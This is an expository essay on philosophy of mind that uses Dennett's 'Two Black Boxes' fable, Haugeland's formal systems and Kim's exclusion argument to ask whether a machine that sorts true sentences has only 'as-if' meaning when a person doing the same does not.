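# As-if meaning and genuine representation: can a machine's truth-tracking be called mere imitation when a person's is not?

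## Syntax, meaning and machines that handle true sentences

Some philosophers of mind hold that a machine that reliably sorts true sentences from false ones only imitates an understanding of them, while a person who sorts the same sentences no more accurately really understands them. In a fable about two black boxes, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett asked what reason anyone could have for describing the two so differently.

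Both sides accept that an engineer could explain every step the machine takes without mentioning what the sentences mean. Whether that counts against the machine depends on what meaning is, and on how a device that works only on the form of sentences can get truths right.

### Intentionality

Intentionality is the philosopher's word for being about something. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) introduce it by contrasting a belief about icebergs, or a film about Paris, with icebergs and Paris themselves, which aren't about anything. Worries, wishes, road signs and weather forecasts also have intentionality.

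The word "intentionality" can mislead newcomers, because it has no special connection with doing things on purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, it comes from a Latin verb for being directed towards a goal or thing. An intention to catch a train has intentionality because it is about a train, and so does the belief that the train is late.

Being about something is an odd sort of relation. Nobody can sit on a chair that does not exist, but people have believed in Poseidon, and a person can want a two-ton diamond though none exists. How the object is described also matters. If you are sitting next to Jones, and Jones is the Mad Strangler, then you are sitting next to the Mad Strangler. But you can hope that Jones will marry your sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will. Such oddities led the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano to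 claim that all mental phenomena have intentionality and that no physical phenomenon does. His claim would rule out intentionality in the sorting machine, but it would also seem to rule it out in the brain, which is physical too. Dennett and Haugeland note that philosophers today do not generally accept that Brentano's claim rules out the mind's being the brain.

A belief can be right or wrong because it is about something, as the belief that there is milk in the fridge is about the fridge. Reference, truth and falsity are semantic properties, which a symbol has because of what it means. Its shape, length and place in a row are syntactic properties, which depend only on its form. Ink on paper can have both kinds, although many philosophers say that a written sentence has only "derived" intentionality, because it borrows its meaning from the people who use it.

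### Formal systems

In *Semantic engines* (1981), John Haugeland, an American philosopher who wrote on the foundations of artificial intelligence, explains how a machine can work by form alone. He starts from the idea of a formal system, which is much like a game. To define one, you specify the tokens, the starting position, and the moves the rules permit in any position.

His example is peg solitaire, which starts with a peg in every hole of a 33-hole board except the middle one. The only legal move is to jump a peg over its neighbour into an empty hole and remove the jumped peg. The weather and the colour or price of the pegs make no difference to the game. Each peg is definitely in a hole or definitely not, and anyone can tell whether a move is legal by checking a finite number of things.

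The pegs hardly matter either, and marbles would do as well. Haugeland goes further and describes a game with two baskets and 33 dominoes, in which the player moves dominoes between the baskets in certain groups of three. It looks nothing like peg solitaire, but the two are formally the same game, because every position in one has a counterpart in the other, and whenever a move leads from one position to another, a matching move leads between their counterparts. "Form" here means a pattern that very different materials can share, rather than the literal outline of an object.

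School algebra is also a formal system. Its tokens are equations, and a move is writing a new equation that the rules allow, given the ones already on the page. To cancel a term from both sides, a pupil only has to notice that the same marks appear on each side, and doesn't need to know what the letters stand for. Haugeland calls a physical device that makes such moves by itself an automatic formal system, and on his account a computer is one. Dennett calls such a device a syntactic engine, because the form of its internal states determines every step it takes, whatever those states may mean.

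### How rules about form can preserve truth

An interpretation is a systematic assignment of meanings to the tokens of a system. Some tokens may then be true or false claims about the world. Haugeland calls a system's rules truth-preserving under an interpretation if they never allow anyone to add a false token to a position that contains only true ones.

A small inference shows how this is possible:

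P or Q
Not Q
So P

The rule behind it can be stated without mentioning truth. If one line consists of a string of marks, then "or", then a second string, and another line consists of "not" followed by the second string, you may write the first string on a line of its own. A device that can compare strings can follow this rule. If the first string is "the key is in the drawer" and the second is "the key is in the coat", the device will have moved from two claims about the key to a third.

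If the first two are true, the third must be true. P and Q can be true or false in four combinations. "Not Q" is true only in the two where Q is false, and of those, "P or Q" is true only where P is true. So the premises cannot both be true while the conclusion is false, whichever sentences replace P and Q.

The result depends on the interpretation as much as on the rule. Keep the rule exactly as it stands, but take the mark "or" to mean "only if". The device will now go from "it is snowing only if it is cold" and "it is not cold" to "it is snowing", which is absurd. Its movements are the same as before. What has changed is the meaning assigned to one mark, and with it the rule has stopped preserving truth. (Finding an interpretation that works can be a real discovery, as Haugeland shows with some arithmetic written in code.)

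If a machine starts with tokens that are true under a suitable interpretation, and its rules preserve truth, everything it writes down will be true. Haugeland's motto for this is that if you take care of the syntax, "the semantics will take care of itself". Such a machine removes an old obstacle to explaining thought. Whether a person has applied a rule of reason correctly depends on what the thoughts mean, so it seemed that someone inside the head, a homunculus, must understand the thoughts in order to apply the rules. But the homunculus would have to think too, and its thinking would need the same explanation. A machine that proves theorems gets the right results without a homunculus.

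This is a strong result, but it covers a narrow range of cases. Truth-preserving rules guarantee true conclusions only when the premises are true. Logic can provide axioms as starting premises, but it can't establish where a key is, so a machine that sorts sentences about keys and coats must get its facts from somewhere else. A machine can also follow its rules perfectly and still be wrong. For example, a chess program that obeys the rule of thumb "never give up a queen for a pawn" might miss a sacrifice that would have won the game.

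Outside logic and mathematics, Haugeland offers rough conditions under which an interpretation makes sense of a system, but no guarantee. The system's outputs should fit together rationally. If it has sensors, the tokens they produce should mostly be correct reports, so a token that appears whenever a rabbit runs past is unlikely to mean "flaming giraffe". Its answers should be relevant to the questions. If someone asks for the capital of Illinois, "Chicago" is a false but sensible answer, whereas a random truth of arithmetic would not be an answer at all. Haugeland admits that the list is motley, and he considers the lack of anything better among the deepest problems facing cognitive science.

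### Syntactic engines and semantic engines

Haugeland calls an automatic formal system a "semantic engine" if it can be interpreted so that following its formal rules is enough to make its outputs true, or at least make sense. A pocket calculator is a simple example. He takes the basic idea of cognitive science to be that people are semantic engines too, but ones whose outputs only have to make sense, not always be true.

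He credits the phrase to Dennett, but Dennett uses it for something nobody could build. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, Dennett (2013) argues that brains are supposed to be semantic engines, because their job is to extract meaning from the energy that strikes the sense organs and to guide the body accordingly. Yet brains consist of vast numbers of molecules that respond to shapes and forces, so they are only syntactic engines. A device that responded directly to meanings would be like a perpetual motion machine. Dennett writes that "Physics will always trump meaning," whether or not the device is alive and whether it contains protein or silicon.

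The word "Gift" means a present on an English label and poison on a German one. A scanner that reads only this word will respond to both labels in the same way, because the same pattern of light reaches it. A better scanner could also check the neighbouring words or the country of origin, but it would still be responding to the form of those further marks. What a word means depends on the habits of a whole community of speakers, most of whom are nowhere near the scanner, and a mechanism, whether a scanner or a nerve cell, can respond only to what physically reaches it.

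In *Self-portrait*, a survey of his own work, Dennett (1994) returns to his first book's answer to how brains handle meaning so well. At any given moment, a brain does what local mechanical circumstances cause it to do, whatever its states mean. But over many generations, evolution can produce brains whose mechanical responses are very often the ones that a grasp of meaning would have called for. Dennett describes brains as syntactic engines that mimic the competence of semantic engines. For example, a bird might take flight whenever it sees a certain dark outline, a response that helped its ancestors survive because the outline usually belonged to a hawk. The bird would also flee from a cardboard cut-out of the same shape, because its response has always depended only on the outline.

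From here on, this report uses "semantic engine" in Dennett's sense, to mean an impossible device that would respond to meaning itself. Haugeland uses the term for a syntactic engine with a sensible interpretation. They differ here over the label, and neither doubts that machines of Haugeland's kind exist.

It is less clear whether "mimic" is the right word. Someone could accept every step about scanners and nerve cells and reply that responding to meaning just is responding to form in a way that reliably matches meaning. On that view brains really do respond to meaning, and the perpetual motion machine was the wrong standard. Others find it unacceptable to say that meanings never cause anything, since then nobody would believe a conclusion because of what the premises mean, and this would threaten knowledge itself. But as long as brains obey physics, both sides have to grant that someone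 could in principle explain each step in a brain without mentioning meaning. So the fact that the sorting machine can be explained this way cannot by itself distinguish it from a person.

Anyone who wants to set the machine apart from a person needs some other difference. Haugeland called this kind of argument the "hollow shell" strategy: however well the machine performs, it does not really understand, because it lacks some further thing X. John Searle, who says that such machines have only "as-if" intentionality, is the best-known defender of a view of this kind. Haugeland contrasts the hollow shell strategy with the "poor substitute" strategy, which denies that machines will ever perform that well. The poor substitute strategy does not apply to a machine that already sorts sentences as accurately as a person does, so the case against such a machine depends entirely on X.

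### The intentional stance

Dennett's way of talking about such machines comes from *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), which uses a chess-playing computer as its example. An opponent could in principle predict the computer's next move by tracing the electrical currents through its hardware. This is the physical stance, and the work would be endless. An opponent taking the design stance would work through the program and assume that the parts do their jobs, but by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complicated for even their designers to predict in this way. The opponent can still treat the machine as a rational player, work out the best move given its goals and its information about the board, and expect that move. This is the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it will act on them sensibly. People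 take the same stance towards one another, and towards a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. The stance can fail, since a badly designed program will not find the best move, and Dennett granted that a chess computer's rationality is "pinched and artificial". Whether to adopt it is a practical choice that does not depend on what the machine is made of, where it came from or whether it is conscious. Dennett thought it misplaced to worry about whether the computer really has beliefs, because the predictions are the same whether one calls them beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots".

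## Dennett's two black boxes and the demand for equal treatment

Dennett first improvised the story of the black boxes in reply to a talk by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim at Harvard on 29 November 1990. Kim's topic was whether higher-level properties, such as mental ones, can cause anything in a physical world. Dennett wrote the story down as a fable with a short postscript in *Two Black Boxes* (1992), and he kept working on it as Kim and others objected. He published a longer version in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and told the story again in *Intuition Pumps*. Dennett (2010) republished the short version and its postscript in a journal.

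### The fable

A copper wire connects two large black boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. When scientists press *a*, the red light flashes, and when they press *b*, the green light flashes. The amber light never seems to flash. After a few billion trials, the scientists are confident that *a* causes red and *b* causes green. Cutting the wire stops the lights, so the buttons' influence must travel along it.

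The scientists expect a simple signal, perhaps one pulse for red and two for green. Instead, each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits. They open box B and find an ordinary computer with a huge program and database. It performs a few billion operations on each string and ends with either a 1, which turns on the red light, or a 0, which turns on the green. The scientists can follow any string through the machine and see exactly why it turned on the light it did. If they send the same string again, they get the same light.

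But they can't predict which light a new string will turn on without working through the whole program by hand. The amber light nearly always comes on when they alter a string from box A or feed in a random one. Opening box A doesn't help. It contains another ordinary computer, of a different make and running a different program. This computer consults a clock at each press, so it almost never sends the same string twice. About once in a billion presses, the wrong light flashes.

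Then the two builders turn up. Al had spent years on an "expert system", a database of true sentences about subjects such as baseball, weather, animals and history, with a program for deducing further truths from them. (Dennett mentions a real project of this kind, Douglas Lenat's Cyc.) Bo, who is Swedish, had built a rival system. Both men grew bored and decided to make a philosophical toy out of their systems. When someone presses button *a*, box A picks a sentence that counts as true in its database, translates it into English, and sends it in ASCII, a standard code for turning letters into bits. Box B translates the sentence into its own programming language, checks it against its own database and flashes red for true. When someone presses button *b*, box A sends a falsehood and box B flashes green. Box B flashes amber if the string is not a well-formed English sentence.

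Anybody can now make a red string by writing out the code for "Whales don't fly", or a green one by writing out the code for "New York is the capital of Spain". The rare wrong lights presumably come from sentences on which the two databases disagree.

The 1992 version leaves it unclear how sentences of different lengths all come out at 10,000 bits. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, box A fills the remaining space with random bits after the full stop, and Dennett kept this detail in *Intuition Pumps*. The padding doesn't quite fit the story, in which tampering nearly always produces amber. "Whales don't fly" takes up fewer than 150 bits, so a scientist who changed one bit at random would nearly always hit the padding and leave the light as it was. The problem is minor because Dennett was willing to add encryption if the scientists' task looked too easy, and a suitable code would make every bit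 matter.

Dennett made the boxes so different inside because, if box B held a copy of Al's system, the scientists might explain the lights by matching the forms of the symbols in the two machines. Instead, the databases have different formats and axioms, and they agree because both describe the same world. Dennett grants that it is bizarre for the scientists never to have tried ASCII, so he sends the boxes to Mars, where the inhabitants have never heard of it.

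### "As if" properties and the builders' reply

Al and Bo's explanation satisfies the scientists, but the philosophers in the fable keep arguing. Some say that red is not quite the same property as truth in English, and others say that truth is too abstract to cause a light to flash. A third group concludes that, since the property of the strings clearly causes the flashes, it can't be a semantic property. They call it an imitation, a mere "as if" semantic property, and say that red and green are really very complicated syntactic properties, though they decline to say which ones. In the 1995 version, they reason that the boxes contain "just" computers, and computers are "just" syntactic engines.

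Al and Bo reply by imagining that the scientists had opened the boxes and found the two of them inside, playing the same trick by the same scheme. The philosophers would then presumably have agreed that the lights depended on genuine truth, or at any rate on what Al and Bo believed to be true. "Can you propose any good reason for drawing such a distinction?" Al and Bo ask. Some philosophers answer that Al and Bo were, in a sense, in the boxes all along because they wrote the data bases, while others decide that nothing has any meaning.

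Two people could play this trick. Dennett imagines two prisoners who know Morse code and whose captors know English but not much about the prisoners' world. The prisoners agree to speak a truth for each dash and a falsehood for each dot, so "Birds lay eggs, and toads fly" spells the letter N. The captors can't read the message unless they know the facts about birds and toads. Dennett then suggests putting Al and Bo in the boxes, sending them to Mars, and having them play the same prank. The Martians will be as puzzled by the two men as by the computers.

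R. Scott Bakker (2016), in *Dennett's Black Boxes (Or, Meaning Naturalized)*, argues that the swap makes a difference. Once the researchers find two human beings in the boxes, he says, their whole investigation changes, because they share a vast background with Al and Bo and can use it to make sense of the signals. He is surely right about the investigation. But he adds that if Al and Bo had been aliens, finding them would only have extended the puzzle. So his distinction is between senders the researchers know how to interpret and senders they don't, and people can be either. It affects how easily the researchers can discover what the signals mean, but has no obvious bearing on whether the signals mean anything.

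### The argument in steps

Dennett added a "Pedantic Postscript" to *Two Black Boxes* because other philosophers insisted that he spell out the story's implications. It makes three points. First, there is no doubt some hopelessly obscure syntactic description that fits all and only the red strings, but nobody who wants a compact and useful explanation can do without words like "true". Second, if Bo were in the box, some equally obscure syntactic description would cover his tendency to turn on one light or the other, because his brain is a syntactic engine too. Third, the difficulty extends beyond meaning, since it would be just as hard to say what physical properties are common to all the sounds people hear as an English "r", or to all red things.

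The point about Bo's brain turns Al and Bo's question into an argument. It has five steps:

1. Every response of box B has a complete syntactic explanation, one that mentions only the form of its internal states.
2. From this the objector infers that the box's semantic properties are only imitations.
3. Every response of Bo's brain also has a complete syntactic explanation.
4. Like cases need like treatment, unless someone names a relevant difference between them.
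5. So the objector must name such a difference, or call Bo's judgements "as if" too, or withdraw the charge against the box.

This is an argument about consistency, and it doesn't prove that box B understands anything. Someone could accept every step and conclude that neither the box nor Bo has real semantic properties. The argument is aimed at people who think that explaining the box syntactically is enough to expose it as a fake. The first three steps don't apply to a philosopher whose reason for calling it a fake has always been that it isn't conscious. That philosopher has already named a difference between the box and Bo, and the remaining question is whether the difference is relevant.

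### Which steps can an objector deny?

The first step is hard to deny, given how Dennett tells the story, because the scientists have traced the strings through the machine and found no gaps. As Dennett himself stresses, they explained each flash separately and never found a syntactic rule for the whole pattern. An objector might raise this against the first step, but it doesn't support the claim that the box is *merely* syntactic. If the missing rule shows that syntax doesn't fully explain the box, the charge of imitation loses its support.

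The second step reports the objector's own inference, so giving it up means either withdrawing the charge or finding a different reason for it.

Dennett expects resistance to the step about Bo's brain, and he says that denying it commits a person to a "downright mystical" doctrine. The charge seems fair if the denial means that Bo's grasp of a sentence moves his neurons in ways that physics can't account for. Haugeland describes the same difficulty for anyone who holds that mind and body are different substances. Physical laws are supposed to account for all the motions of bodies, so an immaterial mind could move a body only by breaking those laws, which few philosophers or scientists will accept.

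The mathematician Roger Penrose denies it on less extravagant grounds. He holds that mathematicians don't discover truths by running an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that a computer could follow. Part of his case comes from Gödel's theorem, which implies that no consistent algorithm can prove all the truths of arithmetic. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett replies with an example from chess. As far as anyone knows, there is no practical algorithm that guarantees checkmate, yet the program on his old laptop beats him every time. The program runs an algorithm for playing legal chess that happens to be good at winning. A brain might likewise run an algorithm that is very good at recognising truths but sometimes makes mistakes.

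Penrose hopes that a future theory of quantum gravity will explain how brains do more than algorithms can. If it does, it would show that Bo's brain is not a computer. But physicists could then explain Bo's answers in terms of quantum gravity without mentioning what any sentence means, so meaning would play no greater role in the physics than before.

The word "syntactic" is ambiguous here. It could mean only that something works without responding to meaning, but that is also true of a kidney, and nobody calls a kidney a syntactic engine. The word normally suggests symbols, and rules that apply to them because of their form. A critic could say that box B is syntactic in this full sense, since engineers built it to run a program, while Bo's brain is a living organ that works by chemistry. That distinction isn't mystical, so Dennett's charge is too hasty here.

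It doesn't let the critic escape the argument, though. If "syntactic" means only "explicable without mentioning meaning", it applies to both Bo and the box, and the inference in the second step counts against both. If it means "working by a program", it may apply to the box alone, but the critic then has to explain why a thing that works by a program can't mean anything when a thing that works by chemistry can.

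The remaining principle is that like cases need like treatment. Hardly anyone would reject it outright, but someone might say that Bo and the box differ in a way nobody can yet name. Such a claim is sometimes reasonable. People could tell gold from fool's gold long before they knew about atoms, but they had tests that separated the two, such as hammering, which flattens gold and shatters fool's gold. Bo and the box respond alike to the only test in the story, so a belief in some unnamed difference between them needs another basis. Perhaps each of us knows from our own case that we mean what we say. If so, that is a reason to be confident about people, but it isn't evidence about the box either way.

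A variation by the blogger jacktlab, in *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, shows how easily a person and a machine get different treatment. Al walks in with pencil and paper before anyone has revealed the secret, and predicts the lights for new strings with 95 per cent accuracy. The most likely explanation is that he understands something the scientists don't. He then builds a small machine, with thousands of circuits where the original has millions, that predicts the lights nearly as well as he does. Jacktlab draws the same conclusion about the machine, but puts "understands" in quotation marks and explains that he doesn't mean to suggest it has mental states. The caution may be justified, but success rates can't justify it, because Al and the machine do about equally well.

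### Hollow shells

Most objectors will want to name a difference between the machine and the person. Their reply then follows Haugeland's "hollow shell" strategy, in which the difference is the X that the machine lacks however well it performs. He compares this to saying that no drink made from coal tar would be wine, whatever it tasted like. Better performance doesn't answer the objection, just as a better taste wouldn't answer the claim about wine. Haugeland considers three candidates for X.

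He calls consciousness the most obvious one. He admits that cognitive science sheds almost no light on it, but thinks that nobody else has much to say about it either. So he asks how anyone can be sure that understanding requires consciousness, or that a sufficiently sophisticated machine would never have it. This reply casts doubt on the objector's confidence but gives no reason to think that machines are conscious. It is also only partly relevant to Dennett's boxes, since nothing in the fable implies that they are conscious or that they think. Dennett calls them "boxes of truths" and says they are agents only in the minimal sense in which a thermostat is one. So both sides can agree that Bo is conscious and box B is not, but they disagree about whether this matters to meaning. In an overview of his own work, Dennett observes that many philosophers, perhaps most, take consciousness to be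 the basis of all intentionality, while he explains intentionality first and consciousness in terms of it.

The next candidate is original intentionality. On this view a computer's symbols have meaning only because people give it to them, as with smoke signals or writing, whereas a person's thoughts have meaning in their own right. Leaving aside magical answers, Haugeland thinks that having meaning in one's own right must depend on how a thing is built and how it is disposed to behave in its surroundings. A book does nothing about the statements printed in it, which is one reason we attribute them to the author. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them, and change them when someone showed it contrary evidence, which would suggest that the opinions were its own.

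Unlike Haugeland's robot, box B doesn't defend its verdicts, and nothing in the fable suggests that it drops a database entry when researchers disprove it. In these respects it is closer to the book. Dennett acknowledges that he could have filled the boxes with robots that had spent long "lifetimes" gathering facts, but says he chose encyclopedias to avoid questions about whether the boxes were really thinking. Because of this choice, a defence of the robot doesn't automatically cover the box, and someone who thinks the box is a hollow shell may not object to the robot.

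The last candidate is caring. Perhaps nothing can mean what it says unless it has a stake in it, and nothing matters to computers. Haugeland answers that whether machines must be like this is the question at issue. If a robot seemed sympathetic, embarrassed or ambitious in the right circumstances, it would be very hard to insist that it had no feelings. Box B shows no sign of caring about anything. But Bo may not care whether New York is the capital of Spain, and he still understands the sentence. So the objector can't require a stake in each sentence, and would instead need an argument that only a creature that cares about *something* can mean anything at all.

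Haugeland concludes that the objector needs "some further criterion or intuitive test" for the inner quality that machines supposedly lack. He thought it more promising to argue instead that machines will never perform well enough for the question to arise.

### What would make a difference principled?

A difference between Bo and the box has to meet three conditions before it can justify describing them differently.

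If an objector says the box lacks some feature X, we should be able to find out whether something has X without first deciding whether it really means anything. "Real understanding" fails this test, because saying that the box lacks it just repeats the charge that the box doesn't really mean anything. "Original intentionality" also fails if it only means having meaning of one's own, but it can pass if the objector says what gives a thing such meaning, for instance a certain kind of history.

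**It must bear on meaning.** Bo has a birthday and the box has a power cable, but nobody thinks either fact settles what a sentence means. The objector has to explain how having X helps make a state about whales, for example, or makes it possible for that state to be wrong about them. Consciousness easily passes the first test, so its defenders mainly need to show that it passes this one.

A rule for telling genuine meaning from as-if meaning must sort new cases. A list with Bo on one side and box B on the other fits the fable but doesn't help with the next case. Someone who proposes that only things made of living cells can mean anything has to accept what follows for oysters and for an intelligent alien with a different chemistry. If the objector patches the rule whenever its results look wrong, they are deciding the cases by something other than the rule.

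In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett uses the word "principled" to mock the wish for something that would stop real meaning from emerging gradually out of purposeless causes. But the three conditions don't require a sharp boundary. Being tall explains why a person can reach a high shelf, even though there is no exact height at which people become tall.

Dennett sometimes seems to want a further condition, that X must make a difference to what the machine can do. In *Get Real*, a reply to his critics, Dennett (1994) describes a team at MIT that was building a humanoid robot called Cog. He writes that telling them Cog would lack "intrinsic intentionality" would be no use unless one could show that without it Cog would blunder about or fail to learn what they wanted it to learn. If Cog could find a thorn in its finger and pull it out, they would hardly worry that some indefinable extra was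 missing. That is sensible advice for engineers, and Dennett grants that some worthwhile philosophy may have no bearing on their problems. As a condition on X, however, it would rule out every hollow-shell objection in advance, because people who raise those objections already grant that the machine performs just as well. Some real differences don't show up in performance. A perfect forgery of a banknote will buy as much as a genuine one as long as nobody finds out, but it is still a forgery because of who printed it. Everyone can explain why the printer matters in the case of money, and an objector who thinks that meaning is similar needs to explain why X matters to meaning.

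## Whether the lights respond to truth or to a syntactic property

Al and Bo say that a red string is a true sentence of English. Some philosophers in the fable say that the light responds instead to a complicated syntactic property. A compromise is that the red strings are the sentences that box B counts as true. The three descriptions apply to nearly the same strings, so only unusual cases can distinguish them.

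### Three descriptions of a red string

"True in English" is the simplest and most useful description of the strings that turn the light red, though it isn't quite accurate. Anyone can use it to make a new red string ("Three times four is two less than two times seven" will do), and it helps to explain why two machines with different programs agree. But the philosophers in Dennett's fable point out that some English truths take millions of bits to write down. They also point out that some of what Al and Bo entered as common knowledge has since turned out to be false, and in those cases the light follows the database rather than the facts.

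Dennett more carefully describes a red string as a fairly short English sentence that box B "believes" true, and he adds in brackets that almost all of its "beliefs" are true. This fits the box's verdicts better, but it is circular if "box B believes it" only means that box B turns on the red light for it. The description is more informative if it means that the sentence, once translated, is in the database or follows from it. Even then, it doesn't explain how a stranger who has never seen the database can keep writing red strings. Dennett's remark in brackets helps explain this, because the stranger can know some of the same truths that are in a mostly true database.

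On the syntactic description, a string is a row of 10,000 ones and zeros, enough for 1,250 eight-bit characters. There are 2^10,000 such rows, or about 2 × 10^3010. Because this number is finite, a complete list of the red ones exists mathematically, and a string's form alone determines whether it is on the list. But nobody could ever write the list out. "Whales don't fly" leaves 9,864 bits free, so if random bits fill the space after the full stop, as in Dennett's longer version, that sentence alone gives more than 10^2969 red strings, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

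Even if someone had the list, it wouldn't explain anything. It would show which strings are red, but not what they have in common or why button *a* only produces strings on the list.

The scientists could give a much shorter syntactic description by defining a red string as one that makes box B's program end with a 1. They have the program and can state this property without mentioning meaning. The program is huge, but they could print it, and it gives the right answer for every string. So Dennett's philosophers could have named their syntactic property. But the program describes only box B. Box A runs a different program, a stranger with a pencil runs neither, and nobody could tell from box B's program alone why box A and the stranger both keep producing strings that turn on the red light.

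A string's form alone doesn't determine its colour. The philosophers find sentences that get a red light the first hundred times and a green light after that, such as one saying that the box has received it fewer than 101 times. The box can count these because it keeps a copy of every input. A syntactic list would need a separate entry for each state of the box's memory, whereas anyone who thinks in terms of truth can see at once that the sentence was true and then became false.

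### No box responds to every truth

Box B gives a verdict on every string after a few seconds. Logicians call a set decidable if some procedure can tell, in a finite number of steps, whether any given candidate belongs to it. Any set of strings of a fixed length is decidable because it is finite, so the procedure could look each string up in a list. But if Bo extended the box to take sentences of any length, and it still always gave a verdict, its red strings would still form a decidable set, unlike the truths of arithmetic.

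Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program. This program would take the text of any program, use the predictor to find whether that program stops when given its own text, and then do the opposite. If the contrary program were given its own text, the predictor's answer would be wrong. For every program and input, a machine can construct a sentence about whole numbers, addition and multiplication that is true exactly when the program stops. A box that flashed red for every truth of arithmetic and green for every falsehood could therefore be used to build the predictor, which is impossible.

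So the extended box must either get some sentences of arithmetic wrong or have a light for "don't know", in which case it will miss some truths. The same goes for any person whose answers come from a procedure that always ends. Penrose denies that mathematicians work like this, but no actual mathematician can settle every question of arithmetic either. "Responding to truth" can't mean responding to all truths and only truths, for the box or for Bo. Anyone who objects that the box isn't responding to genuine truth because it gets some sentences wrong would have to say the same of everyone.

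### A capital city moves

Robert Nozick's account of knowledge offers a more realistic standard. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, adds two conditions to the requirement that a person believe something true. Call what the person believes *p*:

- If *p* weren't true, the person wouldn't believe it.
- If *p* were true, the person would believe it.

A belief that meets both conditions "tracks" the truth. The conditions concern only situations close to the actual one. The condition about truth requires the belief to survive small changes in the situation, so it adds something even when *p* is true and the person believes it. In an example that Nozick takes from Gilbert Harman, newspapers report that a dictator has been killed and then falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. According to Nozick, that person doesn't know the dictator is dead,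 because anyone who had heard the denials would have believed them.

Nigeria moved its capital from Lagos to Abuja in December 1991. Suppose Al and Bo had finished their databases in 1990. In November 1991, "Lagos is the capital of Nigeria" is still true and turns on the red light. But if the government had moved a few weeks earlier, the sentence would have been false and the red light would still have come on. So the box doesn't track this truth. It does much better with "Whales don't fly". If whales did fly, they would presumably have been doing so long before Bo started typing, and he would have entered something else. In general, the box tracks facts that Bo could find out and that haven't changed since he finished his database.

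After Nigeria moves its capital to Abuja, box A still sends the sentence about Lagos when someone presses *a*, and box B still flashes red, although the sentence is now false. The lights match the buttons because the two databases agree with each other, and they would still match if Al and Bo had both copied the same errors from one book. Truth explains why the databases agree about Lagos, since Al and Bo worked separately and each recorded what was then the case.

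Falling behind the facts doesn't show that the box's semantic properties are merely "as if", because tracking is a test for knowledge, and something that fails it may still mean something. Suppose a woman has lived in a sealed room since 1990 with an encyclopedia published that year. People pass her sentences on slips of paper, and she holds up a red or a green card. She gets Lagos wrong after Nigeria moves its capital, for the same reason as the box. But nobody would say she only seems to have a belief about Lagos. Her belief is out of date, which it couldn't be unless it was about the capital of Nigeria. Nozick likewise treats the person who missed the denials as having a belief about the dictator, but not knowledge.

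The woman does differ from the box in other ways. She knows her encyclopedia is old, and she would change her mind if someone slid a newspaper under the door. Those differences may be important, but an objector can't establish them by comparing how well her answers and the box's fit the facts.

### The argument that form does all the work

A critic might accept all of this and still say that truth has no influence on the light. The argument goes like this:

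1. The form of the string and of box B's internal states is enough to cause each flash.
2. So what the string means does no causal work.
3. A property that does no causal work isn't really there.
4. So the box has semantic properties only "as if".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* illustrates the second step with an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a soprano's high note shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the sound's acoustic properties, and other words at the same pitch and volume would have broken it too. Lalor's *It Is What You Think* (1997) reports that Dretske also compared the meaning of a belief to the origin of a brick. When a brick breaks a window, it doesn't matter that the brick came from Hoboken. The worry is that what people believe matters just as little to what they do.

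These examples don't help with the third step. The soprano's words have a meaning and the brick came from Hoboken, regardless of what broke the glass. The critic needs a principle to get from "does no work" to "isn't real", like the one that Kistler, in *The Material Mind*, finds in Plato and calls the "causal criterion of reality", on which everything real can have a causal influence and everything that has one is real. Even this principle only requires an influence *somewhere*, and the meaning of the soprano's words might make the audience cry even though it does nothing to the glass.

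Kim's exclusion argument threatens even that. In *Making Sense of Emergence* (1999), Kim supposes that a higher-level property M, which arises from a lower-level property P, causes some physical event. Given the laws of nature, P is enough for M, and M is supposedly enough for the event, so P is enough for the event and qualifies as its cause. M isn't an intermediate step between them, because P doesn't *cause* M in the way that one domino topples the next. M therefore looks "otiose and dispensable". Kim allows one exception, which is that M keeps its causal role if it can be reduced to P, but then it isn't really a higher-level property any more.

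Kim's argument applies better to some semantic properties of the box than to others. Whether Box B registers a sentence as true depends on the state of its memory, which is enough to turn on the light. But no arrangement of bits is enough to make "Whales don't fly" true, because its truth also depends on whales. In that case P isn't enough for M, so Kim's argument doesn't apply.

Here the critic can use another of Dretske's examples. A vending machine responds to a coin's physical make-up and would accept a good counterfeit. A coin is a quarter only if it came from a United States mint, but the machine cannot respond to that. Its designers relied on the fact that nearly everything with the right make-up is a quarter. Box B is in the same position with truths about whales.

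The same is true of Bo. If he sat in the box and worked the lights himself, his nerve cells would move his finger, and no nerve cell has direct access to the whales. Kim and Dretske were mainly worried about minds like Bo's, not about computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the exclusion argument also threatens biology, geology and meteorology, because it applies to any property that different physical arrangements can share. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the argument is mistaken. Others reply that we still need to know *how* such properties could make a difference.

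Whoever is right about that, the argument applies to Bo as much as to the box. Someone could defend Bo by saying that his beliefs are states of his brain and so do whatever those states do. The same defense would work for the box, whose "beliefs" could be states of its memory. Appealing to Bo's conscious experience doesn't distinguish him from the box, because if physical causes are enough to move his finger, the experience may play no part in moving it.

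### Replies to the causal argument

If the argument is sound, then, nobody's meanings do any work. That is a good reason to look for a mistake in it.

Dennett replies that the scientists can trace every flash and still not know why the red light always follows *a*. Some of the fable's philosophers answer that this regularity isn't causal, and others retort that pressing *a* causes the red light just as turning an ignition key starts a car. That retort is true but doesn't answer the critic, who can agree that the button causes the light and still deny that the truth of the sentence does.

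Dennett shows that we need words like "true" to explain the pattern, but it is less clear that he shows truth is a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about every defence of mental causes that relies on how scientists explain things, since a good explanation may not name the cause. Dennett may have agreed, as Lalor quotes him writing in 1990 that meanings "cannot directly cause things to happen".

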